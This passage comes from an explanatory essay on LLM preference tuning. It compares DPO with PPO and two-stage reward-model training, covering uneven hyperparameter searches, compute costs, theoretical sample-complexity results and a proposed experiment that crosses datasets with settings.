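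The paper reports that PPO's lead is statistically significant, and a paired t-test on the five averages also gives a p-value of about 0.04. This suggests only that PPO would lead on other datasets too if both methods kept their settings. PPO would lead on every dataset and pass the same test even if the team had just tuned it better than DPO.

Ivison and colleagues tuned PPO more extensively than DPO. For DPO, they tried three betas and three learning rates, both spaced by factors of ten, so the best values could easily lie between those tested. For PPO, they tried four KL coefficients and also varied the batch size, the number of responses per prompt and the length of training. The longer search is reasonable because PPO has more settings that can go wrong, but it makes the comparison less even.

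PPO also used far more compute than DPO. A PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while a DPO run took nine hours. In the time PPO took, a team could have tried about nine DPO settings on each dataset.

It could also have trained DPO on more pairs. Three of the five datasets originally had more than 60,908 pairs, and the earlier comparison includes DPO runs on the larger versions:

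| Dataset | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 (500,000 pairs) |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 (158,530 pairs) |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 (180,099 pairs) |

DPO on the larger version beat PPO on the smaller one in all three cases, though by no more than half a point. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, even the StackExchange run would take about 74 hours, slightly less than PPO with its reward model. A team with plenty of labeled pairs might therefore do just as well with DPO, while PPO's advantage is more useful to a team that is short of labels.

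DPO and PPO had the same labeled data, but PPO also trained on responses newly sampled from the model. Such responses can help DPO too. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of responses sampled from the model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With weaker chosen responses, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. PPO's average lead over DPO on this benchmark in the five-dataset comparison was 3.4 points. The effect of sampling is large enough to explain that lead, but the models differ, so this doesn't prove that it does.

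### A gap that tuning would not close

Some of PPO's advantage may have nothing to do with tuning. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage training, which first fits a reward model and then optimizes against it. They begin with unlimited data and perfect optimization, so that no implementation could do better. The result then depends on what each network is able to represent:

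| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model can represent the ideal solution | Both methods reach it | DPO reaches it, two-stage training may not |
| Trained model cannot | Two-stage training finds the best available model, DPO may not | Either can win |

When the trained model is too limited, DPO fits it to the ranking of the given pairs, while two-stage training fits it to the actual goal, the reward of the responses it would produce. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can fall short in this case even with freshly sampled pairs.

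With limited data, DPO has a harder learning problem. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a DPO model has to reflect at every token how much reward is still to come, which also depends on the reference model. The true reward may be simple, for instance because only $k$ of $d$ features affect it. For an artificial task with two-token answers and $n$ preference pairs, Shi and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated reward is at least of the order

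$$\frac{d}{n} \ \text{ for DPO, while it can be as low as } \ \frac{k\log d}{n} \ \text{ for a reward model}$$

In earlier work, 4.2 to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 1,700. Ignoring constants, DPO would then need about 2.4 times as many pairs as the reward model to reach the same error.

It is less clear whether real reward models have this advantage. The lower error requires an estimator that directly limits the number of features in use, which generally takes too much computation. A practical alternative penalizes large weights, but its proven bound is weaker, at $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies when $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, and in that range the practical estimator's bound is no better than DPO's lower bound. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither the feature limit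 nor the weight penalty.

The experiments give the theory some support. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs about safety and helpfulness, using three seeds. The fewer the pairs, the more the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward. Huang and colleagues had found the same ordering in summarization models up to nine times larger. In other tests by Shi and colleagues, two-stage training beat DPO when half of the trained model's layers were frozen, but DPO won when they instead trained only the last layers of the reward model. These restrictions are severe, so the tests confirm the direction of the theory but give little evidence of the size of the gap in a normal recipe.

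The theory also fits almost any published result. Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's lead in Ivison and colleagues' study to a good reward model, and DPO's win in the original DPO paper to a weak one. But a badly tuned PPO baseline would explain that win equally well, and PPO is easy to tune badly. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, PPO fell far below the SFT model until they normalized the advantages. To test the theory on larger models, researchers would have to measure the quality of both rewards before comparing the trained models.

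### Crossing datasets with settings

To separate the effects, researchers would have to train on every dataset with every setting. For dataset $i$ and setting $j$, the score of one run is then

$$S_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ is the general advantage of the dataset, and $b_j$ is that of the setting. The term $c_{ij}$ measures how well the dataset and setting suit each other, and $e_{ij}$ is noise from the random seed. In the invented example above, $a$ and $b$ each have a magnitude of only 0.25 points, while $c$ has a magnitude of 2.25. A study with a single setting measures $a_i + c_{ij}$ and can't separate the two terms. A study with only one seed also can't separate $c_{ij}$ from $e_{ij}$.

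Mahadik and colleagues came closest to this when they tried the same nine settings on Dolci and UltraFeedback, but they used only one seed. The two sets of runs also differed in the number of pairs and in the maximum length of an example, which was 4,096 tokens for Dolci and 2,048 for UltraFeedback. All runs started from SFT models trained on Dolci's companion dataset. The team has released the scores, so others could estimate $a$ and $b$ without training any models.

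A better version would use about five datasets, cut to the same number of pairs and the same maximum length, with nine settings and three seeds for each, or 135 runs in total. Nine runs of Qwen3-8B on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs took 255 GPU-hours including evaluation, so the whole experiment would take about 3,800 GPU-hours, a third of what Mahadik and colleagues used. If the best setting for a dataset is at the edge of the grid, the researchers would have to extend the grid before comparing datasets.

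They would also need separate benchmarks for choosing the settings and for reporting the results. If nine settings are equally good and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of the nine scores will be about 0.7 points too high on average, an error as large as PPO's mean lead over DPO.

Adding PPO would take much more compute, and both methods should get the same number of GPU-hours for tuning. The researchers would have to tune the KL coefficient for each reward model. They should also include a version of DPO that trains on responses sampled from the model and scored by the same reward model, so that PPO isn't the only method that trains on new data.

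Comparing two numbers from this experiment, both in the same unit, would answer the question. The first is the difference in performance between datasets after tuning the settings separately for each, which is what a team gains from better data. The second is the average drop in performance from training on one dataset with the best settings for another, which is what a team loses by copying a recipe without knowing how to adapt it.
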